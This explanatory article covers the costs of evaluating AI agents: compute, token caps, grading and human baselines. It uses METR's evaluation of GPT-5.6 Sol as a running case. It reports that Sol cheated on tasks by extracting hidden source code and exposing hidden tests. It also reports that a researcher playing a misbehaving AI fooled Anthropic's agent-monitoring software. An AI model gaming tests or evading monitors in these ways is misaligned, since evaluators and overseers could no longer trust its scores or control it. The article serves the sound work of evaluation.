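# Who pays for AI evaluation, and what different ways of testing cost

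## What an evaluation buys and what it costs

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned set of tests, with a rule for scoring them and a claim that the scores should support. The claim can be narrow, such as that a chatbot answers tax questions correctly nine times in ten, or broad, such as that a model cannot yet do AI research without people. Companies that build AI systems evaluate them before and after release, and so do outside research groups, government institutes and the firms that buy the systems. Evaluation is part of AI assurance, the wider work of producing evidence that others can rely on about whether a system is safe or meets stated requirements. Evaluations take labour and computing, and the amount depends heavily on the claim being tested.

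### One evaluation, from the tasks to the report

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI flagship model. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents (models that act over many steps, using tools) can do on their own. OpenAI was the developer, the company that builds the system under test. METR was the third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the developer's system or checks the developer's tests. OpenAI supplied access to two versions of the model, its raw written reasoning, a set-up guide for assessors and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text.

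METR had done much of the work before Sol existed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original suite of 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. A task of this kind consists of instructions, a computing environment for the agent, and a grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether the agent passed. METR also needed a human baseline, the results of people doing the same tasks, because it reports a model's ability as a length of human working time. It drew on more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours, and still had to rely on researchers' own estimates for 21 tasks. On episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026), METR's David Rein guessed that the baselines for the main group of tasks had cost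 at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands, and he thought that creating the tasks had cost even more.

Before the main test, METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent, and tries the combination on a small development set to clear up spurious failures. It then launches six rollouts per task, each a complete attempt by the agent. Each rollout has a time limit and a token budget, which caps the number of tokens (word pieces) the model may read and write. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the thousand or so rollouts should take about a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and METR has to restart some of them. Afterwards programs and people flag rollouts that look like cheating, and several reviewers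 read the flagged ones and decide the final scores. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

With Sol, most of the difficulty was in that last step. METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its normal rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. All three figures come from the same rollouts, and METR considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated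 AI research, but for that it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Most evaluations involve more parties than these two. Donors support METR and made its recent hiring possible, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Public institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models on a government's behalf. Customers, the companies and agencies that use a finished system, need to know whether it works on their own cases, which the developer may never have checked. The parties can also divide the cost in different ways. Under developer-pays, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator of its own system. A pooled fund collects money from many payers, and a body they do not control decides how to spend it.

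### Four products

Kaner (2003) told software testers in *What Is a Good Test Case?* that different types of test are more effective for different classes of information. Tests of AI systems provide roughly four kinds of information: a found failure, an estimated failure rate, a ranking, and a check on someone else's claim.

A found failure is a documented case of the system doing something it should not. For example, METR caught Sol packing exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. One such transcript, properly checked, proves that the behaviour happens, however the tester found it. Testers looking for failures can therefore go straight to the situations most likely to break the system and stop at the first failure, but they cannot then say how often it happens. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the failure may be absent or the testers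 may have looked in the wrong place.

Estimating a failure rate takes more tests, and the tests have to represent the conditions that the rate describes; a set chosen to break the system would inflate the figure. A more precise estimate takes more tests still. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. With the larger suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, which METR still considers very wide. Rates close to zero are the hardest to estimate precisely. METR does not publish a time horizon at 99% reliability, partly because it would need many more tasks and because a few broken ones could then change the result substantially.

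Ranking models can be much cheaper than measuring each one accurately, because many errors affect all the models in the same way. If a test suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's time horizon comes out too long, so Kwa and colleagues trusted the trend across models more than the figure for any single one. Even so, METR (2026) warned in a January note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The saving also depends on the kind of test. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, collects results on how far testers can shrink a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) before the order of the models changes. For fixed questions with short answers, one team cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same order. For agents, the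 best reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5.

A test suite can rank models well and still score them inaccurately. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to design cheap test suites that would reproduce the results of 14 established benchmarks. The best suite put about 75% of pairs of models in the right order, out of a possible 91%, because the benchmarks themselves disagree on some pairs. No suite scored above 23 out of 100 for agreement with the actual score levels. The suite with the best ordering gave three strong models 100% each on office-type work, while another suite gave them between 70% and 82%. A customer might be content with such a suite for choosing between two models, but it isn't a sound basis for deciding whether a model is good enough.

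The fourth product, a check on someone else's claim, may need few new tests or none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the developer's own account of the same model family, puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's evaluation supports a weaker statement, that Sol does not reach "Critical", the level above. METR has since published an independent assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. The scarce inputs in work like this are expert reading time and access. Some questions call for an embedded evaluator, a third party who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents, a weakness that no number of rollouts bought from outside would have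 shown.

### The cost model

A short formula covers most of the bill:

**Total cost = F + n(g + r + v)**

- F is the fixed cost of building the tests and the environment they run in.
- n is the number of tests.
- g is the cost of generating one test.
- r is the cost of running it.
- v is the cost of checking the result.

The team spends F once and g + r + v on each test. Tests differ a lot in price, so g, r and v are averages. In METR's case, n is about a thousand rollouts. F covers the tasks, the human baselines and the days spent setting up each new model, so g is close to zero, because another attempt at an existing task needs no new writing. The model's computing makes up r, and the reviewers' reading makes up most of v.

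Where testers need new situations, g matters more. Test generation is any procedure, manual or automatic, that produces the inputs or situations for a test. Random testing picks them by chance from all the possible ones or, in its "constrained" form, only from those that meet set rules. Directed testing steers towards a chosen situation or failure, often by reacting to what the system does. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) sums up the trade-off for simulated driving. Tests that engineers write by hand usually hit their target but take a lot of engineering time. Random tests build up coverage quickly, but many are invalid or uninteresting. Generating tests from a model of the surroundings gives valid and interesting ones, but somebody must first pay to develop the model, which moves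 money from g to F in the formula.

The formula therefore needs one more quantity, the share of tests that are any use. A useful test is one that reaches the situation the tester wants to examine, whether or not the system then fails. For Chance and colleagues that meant a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car while the car could still avoid a collision. If a is the share of useful tests, the running cost per useful test is

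**(g + r + v) / a**

Suppose a team spends $10,000 building a test environment (F) and then runs 1,000 tests (n), each of which costs $1 to generate, $3 to run and $1 to check. The total is $10,000 + 1,000 × $5 = $15,000. If only one test in four is useful (a = 0.25), the team gets 250 useful tests. Each costs $5 / 0.25 = $20 excluding F, or $60 including it. If the system fails one useful test in ten, the team finds about 25 failures, at $200 each excluding F.

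Raising a from 0.25 to 0.5 would halve the $20, so the team could spend another $5 on generating each test, doubling its cost per test, and be no worse off. The value of a depends on the product. Someone who wants the failure rate in ordinary use can use nearly every uneventful test, while someone looking for a rare failure may discard most of them.

Errors in the test environment also lower a. Hugging Face cites two agent benchmarks on which such errors occurred in roughly 40% of rollouts. If an error makes the rollout unusable, a cannot exceed 0.6, and each useful test costs at least two-thirds more than its list price. Cheating also reduces the amount of usable data. When METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

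The number of questions alone is a poor guide to cost. Two suites in Zhang and colleagues' study had 107 and 110 questions, but running them on the same panel of models cost $8.63 and $109.41, respectively. The cheaper suite asked for short answers that a local program could check, so v was almost nothing. The other asked for long professional documents, which cost $75.44 to produce and another $33.97 for a second model to judge. Checking is not always such a large share of the cost. In *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that serve several users at once, judging took about 5.6 times as many model calls as running the agents but still did not dominate the cost of about $0.24 per run.

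Reusing a test suite spreads its fixed cost over many evaluations. If the $10,000 environment in the example is used on ten models, it adds only $1,000 to the cost of evaluating each one, and the $5 cost per test becomes the one to reduce. A customer who needs a single answer about a single system pays the whole fixed cost, and may do better with a cruder environment and some wasted tests.

### What makes a test good

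Software testers worked out a vocabulary for these choices well before AI agents existed. Mark Fewster and Dorothy Graham set out the criteria in their 1999 book *Software Test Automation*, and Fewster (2001), in *Common Mistakes in Test Automation*, restated them as four attributes of a good test case. It should be effective (likely to find bugs), exemplary (it tests more than one thing, so that fewer tests will do), economic (cheap to perform, analyse and debug) and evolvable (easy to maintain when the software changes). Chance and colleagues adapted the list for automatically generated driving tests, and their four terms carry over to AI systems with little change:

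| Quality | What it asks of a test | Where it enters the cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does it detect failures? | a, and the chance that a useful test exposes a failure |
| Efficiency | How few tests reach the goal? | n |
| Economy | What does it cost to develop and run? | F, g, r and v |
| Robustness | How much work does it need when the system or setting changes? | how often F comes due again |

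Economy is the quality of a test that planners most often misjudge, because the cost of running the test is easy to see on an invoice, while the cost of developing it is spread over salaries. Chance and colleagues count both. Fewster also counts the effort of analysing a result, which for an agent's rollout can mean a person reading a long transcript.

These qualities can conflict. A test that covers many things at once keeps the number of tests (n) down, but Fewster notes that it is also likely to cost more to perform, analyse and maintain. A day-long programming task for an agent is a good example. Automating a test makes it more economical after enough runs, but no more effective. If nobody plans for maintenance, updating an automated suite can cost as much as running all the tests by hand.

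For AI systems, robustness is the weak point because the systems change every few months. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026. By May it had attached a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and in June two of the three possible figures for Sol were far above 16 hours. Longer tasks would extend the range, but each needs its own environment, grader and human baseline, and Rein expected the baselines to become "pretty expensive" once the tasks take people weeks or months.

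## Pricing the compute

The computing bill starts with the number of rollouts:

**rollouts = tasks × models × scaffolds × repeats**

Each rollout then costs:

**tokens × token price + hardware hours × hourly price + automated grading**

In the cost model, n is the number of rollouts, r covers tokens and hardware, and automated grading is the part of v that needs no person.

*SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities, budgets about $5,000 for model access, including a margin for contingencies. Running each of its 353 tasks once with every combination of nine models and two scaffolds takes 6,354 rollouts, so the budget comes to $0.79 per rollout. Running everything three times would raise the budget to about $15,000. Generating the tasks with a cheap model adds about $226.

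The hardest number to guess is tokens per rollout. Developers charge separately for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). An agent reads far more than it writes, because at every step the scaffold sends it the history so far. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The finished transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 2.5 million tokens in total.

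Some developers charge less for text that their servers have already processed and stored (cached). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount for reading from the cache and a 25% surcharge for writing to it. At those prices, the input in the example costs about $25 without caching and under $4 with it.

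Evaluators usually estimate the token count with a small pilot, which should include tasks that the agent will fail. On *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which compares agents by both success and cost, failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones, so a pilot on easy tasks will underestimate the cost.

### What an average rollout costs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of what a large evaluation costs. It reports 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The total cost was about $40,000, or about $1.84 per rollout. The logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 115,000 per rollout.

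The $1.84 is not much use for planning. One run of ScienceAgentBench (all its tasks, once) cost $13 on average across the models, while one run of Online Mind2Web cost over $450. The spread within each benchmark is wider still. Hugging Face collected the cheapest and dearest runs on the leaderboard as of April 2026:

| Benchmark | One run covers | Cheapest run | Dearest run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
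| CORE-Bench Hard | reproducing 45 papers | $2 | $510 | 255 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5 | $1,610 | 322 |
| GAIA | questions that need web search | $7.80 | $2,829 | 363 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software issues | $4 | $1,600 | 400 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 | $77 | 405 |
| TAU-bench Airline | airline customer service | $0.31 | $180 | 581 |
| SciCode | 338 programming sub-problems | $0.12 | $625 | 5,208 |

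Evaluation costs differ partly because token prices do. Among the models that Kapoor and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The rest of the difference comes from how many tokens each combination of model and scaffold uses.

The $40,000 total excludes Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, which the team skipped because it expected that one evaluation to cost about $20,000, half as much as all the others together. The leaderboard has since grown, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) draws on 29,923 rollouts from it, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but many combinations are still missing because of the expense. Multiplying the numbers of tasks, models and scaffolds therefore gives the maximum number of runs for a large comparison, and few teams pay for all of them.

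Agents that cost more to run often scored no higher. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and completed 42%. Per completed task, that is about $13 for Claude Sonnet 4 and $1.36 for GPT-5. Hugging Face cites a similar pair on GAIA, where one agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5% right while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%.

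Kapoor and colleagues attribute the Online Mind2Web result to the scaffold, but the model changed as well. Hugging Face similarly attributes a 33-fold spread in cost to the choice of scaffold, based on $22,000 of runs on Exgentic, a framework for running different agents on identical tasks. In *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which uses the same framework, the effects of model and scaffold can be separated for a few entries. Four of the top five use Claude Opus 4.5, and their costs range from $3.78 to $8.54 per task, a factor of 2.3. The other entry uses Gemini 3 Pro with the same scaffold as one of the Opus entries. Both succeed on 62% of tasks, but the Gemini version costs $0.66 per task and the Opus version $3.78, a factor of 5.7. Five entries are a small sample, but they suggest that both model and scaffold contribute to the 33-fold spread, and that the model may well contribute more. A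 planner therefore needs a separate pilot for each pairing of model and scaffold.

Some of the money will also go on unusable runs. After paying for their evaluations, Kapoor and colleagues found that one TAU-bench scaffold contained actual test examples, so they had to discard its results. Errors in the test environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, also waste money, though less than readers might infer from Hugging Face's figure, because Kapoor and colleagues found these errors in roughly 40% of failed tasks, not of all rollouts.

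### PaperBench, item by item

OpenAI's Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. An agent gets the paper, a computer with one graphics processor (GPU) and up to 12 hours. A second model then grades the result against a detailed checklist. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent, and the $1.50 per GPU-hour that Hugging Face assumes, one attempt at each paper costs:

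| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model access for the agent | 20 papers × $400 | $8,000 |
| Automated grading | 20 papers × $66 | $1,320 |
| Hardware | 20 papers × 12 hours × $1.50 | $360 |
| **Total** | | **$9,680** |

Before grading, the testers reran the agent's code on a fresh machine. This took 5.5 minutes on average, which adds less than $3 to the total cost. Three attempts per paper, as in the main experiment, would cost about $29,000. The agents could also use an OpenAI account loaded with $1,000 for their own experiments, so an agent that used it freely could have cost much more.

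Grading is cheap here only because Starace and colleagues chose the grader carefully. They compared several models with human graders, using a score that falls with both missed and false passes and has a maximum of 1. The o3-mini model scored 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. The o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, so grading the full set with it would have cost $16,600, twice as much as the agents' own work. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59, not far above the 0.49 from random guessing, and cost $8 per paper.

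These prices are from March 2025 and apply to models that newer ones have long since surpassed. The best agent in the main experiment scored 21% on the checklist. Because the full test was too expensive for many groups, OpenAI also released a version that grades the code without running it. An evaluation with this version costs about $4,200.

### Tests that train models

Hardware is a small part of the cost of PaperBench, but it matters much more when the test includes training a model. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Each agent had 24 hours per competition on one GPU, so a single pass took 75 × 24 = 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. OpenAI's o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which brings Hugging Face's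 estimate to about $5,500. Running six models three times each would cost close to $100,000.

Most of the money spent on hardware was wasted for at least one agent. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with no GPU, one GPU and two GPUs, and it won medals in 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2% of competitions, respectively. These differences are within the margin of error. In the logs they read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. Giving it 100 hours per competition instead of 24 helped a little, raising its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. A current agent may well make better use of the hardware, and a short pilot without a GPU would be a cheap way to find out.

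Later researchers have saved money by not rerunning the older agents. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) compares a new agent with published MLE-bench scores, citing the expense of a full run. The new agent had two GPUs, while the original results came from machines with one GPU of a different type, so the equipment could account for part of any difference in scores.

*The Well* (2024) is a collection of physics simulations for testing models that learn to predict how fluids, stars or living tissue will behave. To test a new design, a researcher trains it on each of 16 datasets at five learning rates (a setting that controls how fast a model adjusts), for up to 12 hours each time on an H100, a high-end GPU. Testing a design therefore takes 80 training runs, and about 80 times as much computing as training it once. Those runs take up to 960 GPU-hours and cost up to $2,400 at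 Hugging Face's assumed $2.50 an hour. Testing all four designs in the original comparison takes up to 3,840 GPU-hours and costs up to $9,600.

The total depends heavily on what people count. *PhysiX* (2025), which introduced a new model for the same kind of data, put the compute for The Well's baselines at 96 GPU-hours, counting only the best model for each of eight datasets. Including the search over five learning rates gives 480 GPU-hours for a single design.

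### What a run costs now

The costs for these benchmarks mostly reflect models from 2024 and 2025. The Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs on each major model, is a more current guide. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows that at the highest effort setting, the model reads 1.68 billion tokens and writes 54.3 million to complete the index. The writing costs $2,715. The reading would cost $16,800 at full price, or $1,680 if all of it came from the cache. One pass therefore costs between about $4,400 and $19,500, probably towards the lower end because agents mostly reread their own history. The average cost per task is $6.24, compared with $1.42 at the lowest effort setting.

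The cost of testing the same model can change within months. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) had just put Fable 5.1 at $3.76 per task, so Astra must have cost about $1.50. Astra's token prices have not changed since, but its score has dropped from 66 to 57 and its cost per task has quadrupled, probably because the index now contains harder and longer tasks.

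Much of the money goes on the last few points of score. Across Fable 5.1's five effort settings, output for the whole index ranges from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and the score ranges from 58 to 66. The second-highest setting scored 65 at $2.72 per task, and the highest cost 38% more for one more point. Cache prices affected the cost even more. Anthropic had cut its charge for reading cached text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which saved about $1.40 per task. This implies that the model reread nearly two million tokens on an average task.

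The reported cost of a full run can depend on when and how it was calculated. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put the cost at $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, using an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) then began including cached tokens in its cost reports to better reflect real costs.

Long tasks cost more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a separate benchmark of office-type work cost $17.79 per task for Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* reports lower costs for users' own requests, with medians from $0.01 for the smallest model at low effort to $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

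Falling token prices will not necessarily make evaluation cheaper. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after release, which made o3 cheaper to test. But anyone testing the leading model has to pay that model's price, and GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How a token cap changes the result

The easiest way to limit the bill is to cap the tokens in each rollout. Until recently this had little effect on results, because agents tended to get stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported that this was no longer true for hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released from November 2025 onwards made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Raising the budget from 10 million tokens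 to AISI's cap of 50 million let models solve about another 8% of its tasks.

Rollouts were still affordable with the 50-million cap, costing about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks (the size of an AISI suite in a later study) would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI warned that it had too few samples to estimate true success rates precisely and could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

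The later study extended the test to other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. The gains, averaged across the models, varied a lot:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Gain (points) |
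|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

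The margins of error on the two large gains are almost as wide as the gains themselves, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the table starts from the upper end of published caps, and many evaluators use lower ones. AISI's follow-up article, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results can both be true, because scores on these tasks can rise a good deal as the cap increases from 1 million tokens but little once it reaches 16 million.

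The method also helped models score as high as possible on each budget. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one rollout, and McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of them was right. In half the rollouts, the model was told whether each answer was correct. With that feedback, repeated answers added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 without it. Whether this method is fair depends on how the model will be used. A hacker can see whether an attack has worked and try again, but someone asking a medical question usually has no answer key. AISI concludes that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work.

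Longer tasks also need more tokens. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the minimum any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long one took millions; on the same trend, a week's work would take billions. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a time horizon. For the leading models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon (the length of task they complete four times out of five) from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher cap also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

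### Reporting a score with its budget

A score from an evaluation with a spending cap means little unless the cap is reported too. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents, METR described several ways to combine score and spending, three of which are enough for most purposes.

Evaluators usually give each model the same budget and compare the scores. This suits a customer with a known budget, and it works well if scores stop rising early. A low cap can also help rank strong models, which may all pass nearly every task under a high one. AISI found that without its 2.5-million-token cap, success rates on its hacking tasks were too high to calculate a time horizon.

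**Score at the plateau** is the score a model reaches when more spending stops helping. Kwa and colleagues aimed for this with METR's original task suite by setting token limits high enough for success rates to level off. Of the three, it comes closest to measuring what a model can do. However, scores on some tests have yet to level off. All six models on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on AISI's suite of short hacking tasks at 50 million.

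**The spending needed to reach a fixed score** shows how cheaply a model can do a given job. It is good for tracking prices over time, but it gives no figure for a model that never reaches the score.

Cost per success, a measure closely related to the last one, is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports figures for four coding agents on 300 tasks. The most accurate solved 76.67% at $0.52 per task, or $0.68 per success. The cheapest solved 65.67% at $0.10 per task, or $0.16 per success. Over 100 tasks, the cheapest agent costs about $42 less but fails 11 more times, so the most accurate agent is the better buy if each failure costs the customer more than about $3.80. For this reason, *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recommends that anyone who quotes a cost per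 solved task also state the cost of a failure, the token budget, the size of the model and the treatment of invalid runs.

An evaluator can choose between these measures after running the tests. If the software records when each task is solved, one set of long rollouts also gives the score at every smaller budget, so measuring all the budgets costs no more than measuring the largest one. METR cautions that an agent that knows it has a small budget may work differently from one that expects a large budget, so the early part of a long rollout only approximates a short rollout.

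### How high to set the cap

The case for a high token cap is strongest in tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer that wants to show its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack has to consider attackers with plenty of money, and the model's failure at 2 million tokens is weak evidence of what they could do with it. No model completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a lower cap would have reported that no model could complete it. A high cap also allows for falling prices, since an attack that is too expensive today may be cheap next year.

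However, the returns from a larger budget diminish quickly. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size required twice as large an increase as the one before. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens per attempt added 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, that increase can use up to 7 billion extra tokens per model. A single attempt at a task that takes people weeks may need several billion tokens, and a billion cost $1,000 even at GPT-6 Astra's cheapest rate, the one for cached text. The same money could pay for more tasks or more repeats, which would make the estimate more precise.

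More thinking does not always help either. When Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings for the same models, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is weaker evidence against high token caps than it seems, because the models were from 2025 and a reasoning setting controls how much a model thinks before it acts, while a token cap limits how long it can keep working.

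For most evaluations, the sensible cap depends on how performance changes as the token budget grows. AISI and Irregular suggest choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success. A smaller budget produces too few successes, and with a larger one, money goes to rollouts that have already gone wrong. This rule is good for a customer, but it can set the cap too low for a safety test, where a single expensive success may be the finding that matters. McFadyen and colleagues' check suits safety tests better. They divide the points gained between half the cap and the full cap by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) to estimate the gain from a tenfold increase. If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 41.5% at 10 million, the estimated gain is about 5 points. They treat anything below 1 point as nearly flat, so the evaluator in this example should either raise the cap or report 41.5% as a minimum.

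## Pricing the human work

Tokens and GPU-hours have list prices. Most of the human work in an evaluation doesn't, so a planner has to build up the cost from three estimates:

**hours × hourly pay ÷ share of the work that is usable**

Published pay rates give a rough range. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour in a trial. An estimate based on $50 an hour is therefore close to a minimum for skilled programmers.

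### Writing and checking tasks

The price of writing a task depends mainly on how long the task is. METR used to pay outsiders $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task they wrote, though it has since paused the programme. At that rate, an eight-hour task costs $2,400 and a 20-hour task $6,000. In an earlier call for tasks, *Bounty*, METR had in mind a professional earning about $200,000 a year, or roughly $100 an hour. At that wage, writing a task paid about three times as much as doing it once.

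Longer tasks also take longer to check, because the surest check is to have someone solve them. Kwa and colleagues had people complete every task in METR's original suite at least once to confirm that the instructions were sufficient. They also wrote 71 very short tasks and dropped five that more than one person had failed. Errors that checkers miss limit what a test can measure. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge, contain errors. Lee notes that a model therefore cannot score much above 93% without cheating.

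Automation cuts the cost of writing test tasks more than the cost of checking them. A cheap model can draft hundreds of security tasks for a few hundred dollars, as SecProbe's budget shows, but someone still has to find out which ones work. Adapting existing real work also saves on writing. METR's David Rein told AXRP that this also gives more confidence that the tasks are realistic, though someone has to convert each one to run in the test software.

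Some tests need expensive materials. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, chief executive of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone wrote a task. It could also have a short life, because each flaw loses its value as a test once it becomes public.

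Canal's figure is one supplier's estimate, and not everyone agrees that the purchase is necessary. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That might be much cheaper, but flaws that a current model can find are a poor basis for a test meant to be too hard for current models.

### Human baselines

The human baseline for RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research problems in machine learning, consists of 71 attempts by experts, each lasting up to eight hours, for a total of at most 568 hours. That much expert time costs $28,400 at $50 an hour and $85,200 at $150. By comparison, Hugging Face estimates that the hardware for one pass by an AI agent through all seven problems costs $140 to $840. The experts needed the same hardware, but it would have added only about $8,500 even if every attempt had used the maximum of six GPUs.

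The baselines for METR's original suite took 2,529 hours. At $50 an hour, they would have cost about $126,000, which is in line with Rein's rough guess for the main group of tasks. That figure excludes the bonuses METR offered people for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR also recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating.

Many of those hours produced no usable time, because METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts. In HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks, 61% of attempts succeeded, and only 110 of 189 tasks had at least one success. On long tasks the success rate was often below 50%. To see what this does to the cost, suppose a team wants three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks and pays $50 an hour. Suppose too that 60% of attempts succeed on one-hour tasks and 50% on longer ones, and that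 a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one:

| Task length | One attempt | One success | Three successes on 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $50 | $83 | $7,500 |
| 8 hours | $400 | $800 | $72,000 |
| 40 hours (a week) | $2,000 | $4,000 | $360,000 |
| 160 hours (four weeks) | $8,000 | $16,000 | $1.44 million |

A successful baseline for a week-long task costs 48 times as much as one for an hour-long task, even though the task is only 40 times as long. Failed attempts would cost less if people gave up early. But Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to quit their jobs, and those who did would probably want more than $50 an hour. Writing the tasks could cost as much again, since 30 four-week tasks at METR's old rate of $300 per hour of task length would also come to $1.44 million.

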